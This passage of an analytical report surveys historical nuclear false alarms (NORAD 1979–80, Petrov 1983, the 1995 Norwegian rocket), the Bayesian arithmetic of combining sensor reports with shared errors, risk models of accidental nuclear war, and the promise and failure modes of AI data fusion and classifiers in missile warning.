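| 0 minutes (2:26 a.m. in Washington) | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
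| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a display conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have supposedly already landed; a threat assessment conference begins, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
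| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, assured Carter that officers had recognised the error within two or three minutes, because the satellites and radars had reported nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the alarm continued for another half hour. The Pentagon officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but calling it automatically set the Pacific command plane in motion.

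Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings recurred. A software change that should have caught the error did not catch it immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again, and this time the alert lasted 17 minutes. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers handled it without a threat assessment conference.

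NORAD then added an error check to its messages, changed the format of the filler and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to others. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* judged that the message changes should prevent a repeat. It also noted that NORAD had built a separate site for testing software in response to the 1979 alarm.

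A story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably describes this alarm. Former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

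The hour of the call fits June, and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night. The figure of 2,200 also suggests June, because it looks like an error from a chip that turned zeros into 2s. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to 1979, so he may have merged two events. If the call did come in June, people were still passing a false count up by telephone after staff at the command posts had stopped believing it.

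### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers at a Soviet satellite control centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more, five in total by most accounts. The supposed weapons were Minuteman missiles, the American land-based type (UPI, 2019). The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a plume would stand out against dark space. That night, sunlight reflecting off high clouds reached the sensor at the same angle and looked like a series of launches.

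The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the satellite system, which was new. He also said he had been far from certain. Soviet ground radars detected nothing in the following minutes, and after about 20 minutes it was clear that no missiles were coming.

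Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the satellite data were sound. He commanded no missiles, so he could not have refused to launch any, as popular versions claim he did. If he had reported a real attack, the General Staff and the political leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and the radars would still have detected nothing.

His answer mattered because a confirmation from the satellite centre would have reached leaders several minutes before radar evidence could contradict it. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very poor. Nobody can say how the leaders would have reacted.

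### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar tracked it. The rocket was large, climbed steeply and dropped its stages, much like a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian planners had long worried that a single missile might explode high above the country and blind its radars before a larger attack.

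Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. By most accounts, further tracking showed within about ten minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

In this case the radar correctly detected a real launch, and the mistake was in interpreting it. This is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state while it was still going on. It is harder to establish how seriously Russian officers took it, because the main evidence is Yeltsin's remark, and sceptics suspect that he dramatised the event to draw attention away from the war in Chechnya.

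### Would better automation have helped?

The five cases only partly support the lesson people usually draw from them, that machines make mistakes and human judgement catches them. Brown expressed much the same belief in 1980, when he told Carter that a "semi-automated" system was necessary because missiles arrive so quickly, and that he relied on human safeguards to catch every false alert.

| Alarm | Likely effect of better automation | Reason |
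|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Prevented, once engineers had foreseen the problem | Software can predict where the Moon will be and reject its echo |
| Simulated data, 1979 | Worsened, unless the software could recognise test data | Realistic test data would give a fusion program a consistent picture of an attack |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Prevented | An automatic check can compare each outgoing message with the data behind it |
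| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Prevented if the software waited for radar; worsened if it confirmed launches from satellite data alone | The satellite computers treated the reflections as real launches |
| Research rocket, 1995 | Missed, unless someone had entered the launch notice | The track was accurate, and the missing information was in a government office |

People also caused some of these alarms. Staff ran the 1979 simulation on equipment that could reach the live displays, and officials failed to pass on Norway's notice in 1995. The chip failed on its own in 1980, but engineers had chosen to use blank attack warnings for a routine line test. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) attributed the American alarms to a malfunctioning chip and lax test procedures.

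Officers caught the American errors with the help of other machines. In June 1980 the same boards showed both the false totals and the sensors' own indications, and anyone could see that they disagreed. A simple program could have made that comparison in less than a second. The essential safeguard was a second set of data that had not passed through the faulty device, because without it a person would have been guessing.

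More automation could have made the 1980 false alarm harder to catch. SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different numbers, which was one clue that the data were false. If all the command posts had shared one merged display, they would have seen the same wrong number, and crews could have found the error only by checking the sensor data behind it.

Petrov's case gives stronger support for human judgement. The warning system kept reporting missiles and he had no radar data yet, so he relied on his knowledge of how a nuclear war might begin. A programmer could write the same idea as a rule, such as "treat fewer than ten missiles as an error". But a system using that rule would also dismiss a small real attack, or a single missile fired without authority. Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness, and it led him to the right conclusion because there was no attack.

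### What successful catches can't tell us

All five warnings were false, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking at the data would have been right each time. These cases therefore show little about how quickly people would recognise a real attack. Brown worried about this in 1980, when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that arrived during the confusion over the false data.

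The record is also subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so the list would consist of successful catches even if the checks were poor. Five successes would be weak evidence even without this bias, because a check that fails one time in four would still catch five alarms in a row about 24 percent of the time.

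The list also leaves out alarms that never became public. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but had kept no record of these incidents before June 1980. The details of the six-second display on 28 May stayed secret for decades. Almost nothing is known about false alarms in China.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because many steps, all under senior control, stood between starting bomber engines and sending the aircraft to attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, replies that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

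The senators and Sagan can both be right. The senators described two days in June 1980 when officers had blank sensor displays and little reason to expect an attack. Sagan worries about a day when the sensors show something real and the officers already fear a war. Of the five alarms, only Petrov's came at a time of comparable tension, and Petrov himself is the main source for how he reasoned.

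## How two sensor reports combine, and what shared errors do to the result

Officers who receive a missile warning already have some idea of how likely an attack is, and each sensor report should change that estimate by a definite amount. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount. It starts from the prior odds, which are the odds of an attack before any alert, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each sensor:

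posterior odds = prior odds × satellite likelihood ratio × radar likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the chance of an alert during an attack divided by the chance of the same alert when there is no attack. Multiplying the satellite and radar ratios is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, so that a false alert from the satellites does not make one from the radar more likely.

### A worked example

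Suppose, purely for illustration, that the odds of an attack beginning in a given hour are 1 to 1,000,000, and that each sensor alerts in 99 percent of attacks and in 0.1 percent of hours without an attack. On average, there would be one attack in about 114 years, and each sensor would produce about nine false alerts a year.

Each alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. One alert raises the odds of an attack to 990 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 0.1 percent. A second, independent alert multiplies the odds by 990 again, which raises the probability to about 50 percent. Attacks are so rare that even when two sensors this accurate agree, the chance of a false alarm is still about even.

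Suppose that one satellite false alarm in ten also produces a radar false alarm. When there is no attack, the chance that a radar alert follows a satellite alert then rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The radar alert's likelihood ratio drops from 990 to 9.9, and the two alerts together give a probability of attack of only about 1 percent.

| Share of satellite false alarms that the radar repeats | Likelihood ratio of the radar alert | Probability of attack after both alerts |
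|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 990 | 50% |
| 1% | 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | about 1 | 0.1% |

In every row, the radar detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alert in 0.1 percent of quiet hours, so testing the radar alone would give the same result each time. Engineers can find the difference between rows only by studying the false alarms of both sensors together.

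### How often two false alarms coincide

Suppose that a satellite and a radar each produce ten false alarms a year, and that officers treat two alarms as one event if they occur within ten minutes of each other. Each satellite false alarm then has a 20-minute window, from ten minutes before it to ten minutes after, in which a radar false alarm would appear to confirm it. The chance of a radar false alarm in that window is 10 × 20 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.04 percent. With ten such windows a year, chance alone produces a double false alarm about once in 260 years.

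If 1 percent of the satellite false alarms come from a fault that also triggers the radar, a double false alarm occurs once in ten years. Halving both sensors' false alarm rates cuts chance coincidences to a quarter but shared false alarms only to a half. Narrowing the time window doesn't remove shared alarms that arrive together.

In this example, shared faults become the main source of double alarms once they cause more than about one satellite false alarm in 2,600. At ten such alarms a year, 2,600 would take 260 years to accumulate. Operating experience therefore can't show that two sensors are independent enough, so engineers have to examine the design for possible shared faults.

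### Where shared errors come from

A common-cause error is one fault that makes two supposedly separate sources wrong together. Using two sensors that rely on different physics removes some of these errors, but others arise before or after the sensors take their measurements.

One way a satellite error can affect a radar report is through cueing, in which a satellite report is used to point the radar at a patch of sky. If the radar's software also lowers the detection threshold there, it may accept noise that it would normally reject, and the radar alert would then be partly a result of the satellite alert. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to four multiplied false detections by about a hundred. A crew told to expect a missile may also judge a doubtful echo less strictly.

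A fault in a shared computer or link can corrupt good data from both sensors. According to Marsh, Strategic Air Command received satellite and Pave Paws radar data directly in 1985, so it could compare its own calculation of a submarine attack with NORAD's. But it received data from the northern radars, which watched for intercontinental missiles, only through NORAD. A fault at NORAD could therefore have affected the radar evidence of an intercontinental attack and NORAD's summary of the satellite evidence at once.

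Double counting occurs when one report arrives by two routes and the software fails to delete the copy, so a single observation looks like two. The copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would arrive whether or not the original was right. Some copies are harder to recognise. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that one data stream may already contain measurements from the other, or that both may rely on the same map or prior estimate. An intelligence summary that mentions "indications of a launch" could be repeating the satellite report that an officer is trying to check.

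A machine-learning model trained on both feeds could also introduce shared errors, because one gap in its training data could distort how it reads both sensors.

A natural event such as a solar storm can also affect both sensors. Charged particles can disturb a satellite's detectors while the aurora returns radar echoes. Marsh notes that NORAD had a Solar Center to report solar activity during an alarm.

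A harmless rocket can cause a false alarm even when neither sensor makes an error, because both correctly detect a launch. The Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 could have passed a two-sensor test and still alarmed Moscow.

### Combining position tracks

Shared errors also affect estimates of where a missile is and where it will land. Tracking software attaches a variance, the predicted average squared error, to each estimate. A variance of 100 square kilometres corresponds to a typical error of 10 kilometres.

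If two tracks have independent errors, the software can combine them by adding the inverses of their variances. For two tracks with variance 100, this gives 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, so the combined variance is 50 and the typical error falls from 10 km to about 7 km. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same kind of example to show the danger of shared errors. If both tracks contain the same error, averaging them removes none of it, and the true variance is still 100. If the software treats the errors as independent, its 95 percent range would miss the missile about 17 percent of the time.

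Often nobody knows how strongly the errors are related. The usual remedy is covariance intersection, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits to Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann. For a single measurement, the rule is:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two tracks, V is the combined variance, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The two weights, w and 1 − w, add up to one, so the rule never counts the same information twice. Combining two tracks that each have variance 100 gives a combined variance of 100, whatever the weight.

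Covariance intersection can still improve a track when the sensors are precise in different directions. Suppose one track has a variance of 100 from north to south and 2,500 from east to west, while the other has the reverse. With equal weights, the rule gives a variance of 192 in both directions. Each track compensates for the other's weak direction, though the result is less precise than the variance of 96 that independent errors would justify.

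The stated variance is never smaller than the true one, provided that each original track doesn't understate its own error. But the method loses precision. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the results pessimistic because the method treats the sources as totally correlated and can't use any independent information they hold. Engineers would like a less pessimistic method for sensors that share some errors but not all. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods that assume no knowledge of the correlation as mature, and methods for partial knowledge as still an active research area.

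*Principles of Robot Autonomy* also recommends checking whether actual errors match the stated ones, since a persistent mismatch suggests an overlooked correlation. Missile warning crews have plenty of data for this check from the real launches they routinely track, but far less from cases where two sensors give false alarms at the same time.

Understating position errors can also produce a wrong count of missiles. Software decides whether two reports concern the same missile partly by checking whether their stated errors could explain the distance between them. If those errors are too small, it may list one missile as two. Covariance intersection reduces that risk, but it cannot establish that a missile exists. It would have combined two tracks from the simulated attack of 1979 into a cautious position estimate for a missile that did not exist.

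### How a crisis makes a false alarm more persuasive

The prior odds come from intelligence about the other country's forces and intentions, and from what officers and leaders already believe, not from the sensors. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models how an intelligence analyst could revise a threat estimate as signals arrive. The analyst must also choose when to alert a leader, weighing a false alert against a missed attack and allowing for the time response plans take.

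In missile warning, the prior may be less explicit. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence. During a crisis, intelligence already supplied one of the two, so a positive report from a single sensor could be enough for high confidence.

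Blair also reported that NORAD worried about sabotage and would treat an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. Taken literally, these rules could have produced a high-confidence warning from political tension and a broken radar. His account concerns Cold War practice, and the current rule is not public. According to a history that Barrett and colleagues cite, Russian forces had a partly similar arrangement in which radars alone could support an attack warning, though the criteria might be stricter and the tracking time longer.

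The table applies the earlier illustrative sensors to three different priors.

| Odds that an attack begins in a given hour | After one alert | After two independent alerts | After two alerts, if the radar repeats 10% of satellite false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 (calm) | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 to 10,000 (crisis) | 9% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 to 100 (the worst hour of a crisis) | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |

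Raising the prior in a crisis is reasonable, since an attack is more likely. But the sensors don't become more accurate, and a false alarm gains as much credibility as a real warning. If one sensor is enough during a crisis, the protection from requiring a second sensor to agree is also lost. A sensor with ten false alarms a year has about a 56 percent chance of producing at least one in 30 days, whereas false alarms from two such sensors would coincide by chance once in 260 years.

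The equal weighting that Blair describes also implies a very high prior probability of attack during a crisis. One alert in a crisis is as convincing as two independent alerts in calm times only if the crisis makes an attack 990 times more likely. In the worked example, that means roughly even odds of an attack within 30 days. Some crises might justify that belief, but a rule that applies whenever tension is "high" would extend it to all of them.

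Leaders can also count the prior twice. Suppose intelligence raises the estimated odds of an attack 100-fold, and a commander includes this when reporting a 9 percent probability after one alert. If the President then adjusts the commander's figure for the same intelligence, the estimate rises to 91 percent without any new evidence. A commander can prevent this by reporting what the sensors detected separately from the assessment of the political situation.

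### Models of nuclear war caused by a false alarm

Estimates of how often false alarms could lead to nuclear war range from about once a year to once in tens of thousands of years. They differ mostly because researchers make different assumptions about policy and shared errors.

Marsh's 1985 thesis compared two versions of launch on warning. In the first, a President might fire after one type of sensor had reported an attack. Marsh took six false alarms over six years, or one a year, and concluded that the expected wait for an accidental war would be at least a year. The wait would be longer if the alarms ended quickly or the President hesitated.

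In the second version, the President waits for both satellites and radars. A mistaken launch would then require two false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allowed for carrying out a launch order. For intercontinental missiles, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of this is 27 divided by 525,600, the number of minutes in a year, so the expected wait is 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the limit is nine minutes and the expected wait is about 58,400 years. Marsh considered these figures conservative because the two alarms would also have to come from different types of sensor and agree on the launch and impact points.

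These results depend on Marsh's assumption that the alarms are independent. If 1 percent of them affected both types of sensor, a double alarm would occur about once a century instead of once in 19,467 years. The data also fit the model badly, because the simulated attack of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980 were computer and communications faults, which can make several sources appear to agree.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a far more alarming result from NORAD's figures. They concluded that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Marsh had objected to earlier work by Sennott and Crissey because it counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, even those about real missile tests. Their earlier work also assumed that retaliation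 was automatic if officers did not resolve an alarm in time.

Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model in 2013 using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. They ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In their model, leaders consider a launch in calm periods only after reports from two types of sensor, but in a crisis one unresolved report may be enough. They took the frequency of alarms from NORAD's conference figures for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's system behaves much like the American one.

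The risk in this model depends heavily on time, because officers need time to expose a false alarm. The model's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) puts the most likely average time for resolving an alarm at 3.5 minutes. It also puts the decision time for an American leader who acts on one type of sensor at about 20 minutes for an intercontinental missile and just over three minutes for a submarine missile. By the model's formula, about 0.3 percent of intercontinental missile alarms and 40 percent of submarine missile alarms would still be unresolved when that time ran out. In the model, moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cut the median risk to a third.

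The overall median was a 0.9 percent chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year, with a mean of 2 percent and a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

These results depend heavily on a guess about what leaders would do. For calm periods, the model uses one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which a leader considered a response and did not launch. Applied to this case, Barrett and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which averages one in two. Evidence that leaders are much more cautious would reduce the estimates sharply.

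The model's variables are also uncorrelated unless one explicitly depends on another. In the model, a threat assessment conference results from confirmation by a second sensor, but the conferences over the 1979 simulation and the 1980 chip took place without such confirmation. The historical rate therefore includes some effects of shared faults, but the model counts them as confirmations by a second sensor. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. The absence of a war over 37 years is a weak test of the model, since it would rule out only an average risk above about 8 percent a year.

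Broader estimates mix false alarms with other causes. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) put the expected probability of nuclear war over the 66 years from 1945 above 50 percent, or at least about 1 percent a year if the risk was constant, including wars that grow out of a crisis or a conventional conflict. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, set out 14 scenarios for nuclear war and collected 60 historical events that could have led to it, but deliberately gave no overall probability. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* argues that breaking a catastrophe into sequences of events can still reveal dangers people would otherwise miss, even though the method needs much more research before it can treat nuclear deterrence in depth.

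The most useful missing number for launch confirmation is the share of false alarms that satellites and radars have in common. Neither Marsh nor Barrett and colleagues estimate it. Estimating it would require records of individual alarms from both types of sensor, and NORAD has not released even its annual totals since the mid-1980s.

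## What AI data fusion adds, and how it goes wrong

Once officers know the likelihood ratios, they can combine two sensor reports with a single multiplication. Most of the work in data fusion comes earlier, when software puts the reports into a common form and matches those that concern the same object. AI could do parts of this work faster, and on far more data than a crew can read. It also makes errors that older software doesn't, because engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

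### From separate reports to one assessment

A fusion system works in six steps. Governments keep their missile-warning designs secret, so the table lists methods typical of sensor fusion in general.

| Step | What the software does | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Reads each feed and converts it to a common format | Fixed rules for sensor data, language models for written reports |
| Align | Puts every report on one clock and one map | Geometry and statistical filters |
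| Link | Decides which reports concern the same object | Statistical distance tests and matching algorithms |
| Classify | Labels the object a missile, a space launcher, a satellite or a false track | Trained classifiers or hand-written rules |
| Score | Attaches a confidence to the label | Bayes' rule or the classifier's own output |
| Present or pass on | Shows the result to a person or sends it to another machine | Ordinary display software, language models for written summaries |

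The software has to align the reports because satellites and radars measure different things and each sensor timestamps its reports with its own clock. It converts the reports to positions and projects them to the same instant. At an intercontinental missile's speed, a one-second clock error shifts the missile's estimated position by about 7 km.

To decide whether two reports describe the same missile, the software checks whether measurement errors could explain the gap between their positions. Suppose a satellite track and a radar track each have a typical error of 10 km in one direction, and the errors are independent. The variance of the gap is 100 + 100 = 200 square kilometres. If the positions are 20 km apart, the squared gap divided by the variance is 400/200 = 2. A common rule accepts any result below 3.84, which keeps 95 percent of true pairs, so the software treats the two reports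 as one missile. If one clock is two seconds off, the gap could grow to 34 km. The result would rise to 5.8, and the software would list two missiles when there is only one.

In a large attack, 200 satellite tracks and 200 radar tracks would form 40,000 possible pairs to compare, far too many for a crew to examine. A computer can find the best overall match in well under a second with algorithms from the 1950s, so this gain in speed doesn't depend on machine learning.

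Machine learning applies mainly to classification. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, contrast it with rules-based software, which follows "if-then" statements that engineers write by hand, as in an aircraft autopilot. A trained classifier finds patterns in labelled examples. It can use relationships that nobody knows how to write down, but engineers may not be able to tell why it gave a particular answer. Hruby and Miller cite three specialists who expected nuclear systems to remain rules-based because the consequences of failure would be so severe.

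Language models can extract names, dates and places from a written intelligence report that tracking software could not use, and they can draft the summary that a commander reads. Because they generate free text by predicting which words are likely to come next, their output can contain a detail that was in none of the sources.

### The Pentagon's request for a fusion engine

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose a system covering all six steps. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (deadline 24 September), describes a system the Pentagon wants, not one already in service. It concerns "space and missile threats" and doesn't mention nuclear weapons or launch confirmation, but it is general enough to fit either missile defence or nuclear early warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon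 looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, discusses it as a tool for missile defence, where crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, treats it as a sign of what AI could do in nuclear early warning.

DIU wants the software to merge live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. This goes well beyond the fusion at Buckley, which combines data from infrared satellites. The software would also put intelligence about a country's intentions into the same output as the sensor evidence. A leader who then adjusted that output for the political situation could count the same intelligence twice. Reporting sensor evidence and intelligence separately prevents this error.

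The software must display its results within five seconds of receiving the data, and DIU would prefer two. It should normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, or roughly 200 times the usual load. DIU sets no comparable figures for accuracy, false alarms or calibration. It will favour vendors who can show "significant" improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but does not define the term.

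Several of the requirements would help people check the output. DIU asks for transparent reasoning, a confidence score, and a record of where the data came from and what has been done to them. Vendors must also document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. Peck describes the planned system as open-source, but DIU specifies open standards, which are shared formats that let other systems connect but don't give outsiders access to the code.

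Alerts would support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", so the same alert could be handled under either kind of human control or trigger another machine with nobody involved. DIU also wants fast machine-to-machine links to drive automated command and control, but does not specify which alerts should go to which workflow. If an armed force used such a system to confirm launches, the choice of workflow would matter far more than the difference between two seconds and five.

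The possible time saving is modest. The earlier timetable allows two minutes for assessment. Cutting that to five seconds would give a leader almost two more minutes, which would help most against a missile launched from a submarine. But people spend part of those two minutes checking the result, and faster software shortens that part only if they check less. Software also can't shorten the wait for radar contact.

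The volume of data is a better argument for AI fusion. The Pentagon's planned low-orbit satellites may have to pass the tracking of a single missile from one to another several times during its flight, and crews could not match all those reports by hand.

### Measured gains in missile warning

The most specific public evidence for machine learning concerns separating real satellite tracks from false ones, a narrower task than fusion. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes a $5.4 million project that won a Space Systems Command competition in 2022. Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Crews sort these tracks at the start of the chain, and most never become warnings to leaders.

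Together, the two figures imply about five real events a month, but Hayes cites an account of six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley. The two figures probably count different things, and Sodders does not explain how they relate.

Northrop Grumman, the contractor, trained its software on archived tracks from the SBIRS satellites. The software compares dozens of features, including speed, motion and altitude, and estimates in real time whether a track is real. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, gives 70 percent. An 80 percent cut would still leave 240 false tracks for each real one.

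The strength of the claim that no real event was lost depends on how many real tracks the test contained, and Sodders gives only the total. If the test had the operational ratio of 1,200 to one, it contained about 83 real tracks. A program that missed none of 83 could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which would be worrying in a nuclear warning system. If half the tracks were real, the same calculation would put the limit near one in 17,000, which would be very good.

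How the program handles a track it considers false also matters. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events that operators see. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, in January 2024 that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. Labelling doubtful tracks is safer than hiding them, because a hidden track could be a real missile, but it leaves the operator with as many tracks to consider.

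The software's current status is unclear. The Space Force planned to accept it for operational use by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the year it would be integrated into the ground stations. Agahi still writes of what it could do "if successful". In September 2025 the squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software under the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) programme. Space Operations Command says this software improves speed and accuracy, but gives no figures and doesn't mention machine learning.

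Agahi lists two further ways software could help with false alarms. It could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and it could look for unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. No published measurements show how well either works. A program that monitored only the sensors would have missed the faulty chip of 1980, which was in a later part of the warning system. There appear to be no public figures for how much time AI fusion saves in confirming a launch, or for how often a fused assessment is wrong.

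### Learning about attacks from simulations

A classifier can learn what a missile looks like in sensor data from the many launches in test flights and conventional wars, but it has no real examples of a nuclear missile attack because no country has ever suffered one. Hruby and Miller write that engineers may have to supplement the launch data with physical models of rocket combustion for newer or rarely tested missiles. Failures of the warning system are even rarer, so simulated examples of them need particular care.

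A simulated attack reflects its designers' assumptions about how many missiles an enemy would fire, from where, in what order and with what decoys. A classifier trained on such attacks learns to recognise attacks that fit those assumptions. If engineers test it on new attacks from the same simulator, it may score well and still fail against an enemy with a different plan. A second simulator, built by a separate team, would expose some of these failures, but both teams might draw on the same intelligence about the enemy.

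Simulated training data can also make a false alarm more convincing. Software trained on simulated attacks would have classified the test data that strayed into NORAD's warning system in 1979 as a typical attack.

Reliance on simulation is likely to continue. DIU favours vendors that can generate or use synthetic data, and expects vendors to demonstrate their systems in an unclassified test environment, which presumably excludes most real warning data. Engineers also have the fewest real examples of the largest bursts of data, which might accompany a mass attack.

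### Unfamiliar missiles and conditions

Hruby and Miller call it "brittle failure" when an AI system fails abruptly in a situation outside its training. The system may give a badly wrong answer with no sign of trouble.

The arithmetic of a simple classifier shows why. Suppose it calculates a raw score for each of three labels: missile, space launcher and false track. It then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, so raw scores of 2, 0 and −1 become 84, 11 and 4 percent. If an object's measurements are so unusual that all three raw scores double, to 4, 0 and −2, the percentages become 98, 2 and 0.2. The classifier's confidence is higher even though the object is unlike anything in its training data, because the percentages compare the three labels with one another and don't measure how closely the object resembles that data.

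Such an object could be a missile with a new engine or a weapon that glides instead of following a ballistic arc. The classifier could dismiss a real weapon as a false track or report a harmless rocket as a missile. Stengel told C4ISRNET that Northrop would have to add other countries' new or modified weapons to the training scenarios. But Northrop cannot add a weapon in time for its first use if nobody outside the weapon's own country has seen it. DIU also complains that threat models are hard to keep current with existing tools.

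The sensors are changing too. According to Reim, the 80 percent result applies to false tracks from SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. A satellite in low orbit moves quickly over the ground, so the background in its images keeps changing, and a classifier trained on the SBIRS archive might perform worse on them. Stengel reports that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks. Some of these may be of kinds too faint for the older satellites to record.

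Engineers can add a separate test that measures how much an object differs from the training examples and labels it "unknown" if the difference is large. This is safer than forcing a choice among familiar labels, but it gives crews more doubtful cases to resolve by hand, often when they are busiest.

### What a score of 99 percent means

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the system is right. If a calibrated system scores 1,000 tracks at 90 percent, about 900 of them are real missiles. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the mismatch tends to grow when conditions differ from those in training.

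A classifier calibrated in the laboratory can still mislead a crew if false tracks are far more common in operation than they were in training. Engineers often train on roughly equal numbers of real and false examples, because a program trained on 1,200 false tracks for each real one can be right more than 99.9 percent of the time by calling everything false. If the classifier is well calibrated on an equal mixture, a score of 99 percent means the evidence favours a missile by 99 to one. But by Sodders' ratio, the odds before that evidence are 1,200 to one against a missile. The table shows what the same score would mean with different mixtures of tracks.

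| False tracks for each real missile | Share of tracks scored at 99% that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 (balanced training data) | 99% |
| 12 (many launches under way) | 89% |
| 1,200 (Sodders' ratio) | 8% |

Engineers can correct the score for the true ratio, but they need to know it, and it changes from day to day. A correction suited to a quiet month would make scores too low during a war with hundreds of launches a day, and a wartime correction would make them too high once the war ended. It isn't known how Northrop handles this.

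Very high scores are also hard to verify. To show that tracks scored at 99.9 percent are wrong no more than once in 1,000 times, engineers need about 3,000 such tracks without an error. Missile launches are common enough for a test of that size. A score for the statement "this is a nuclear attack" can't be tested this way, because there have been no attacks to count, but it would look just as precise on a screen.

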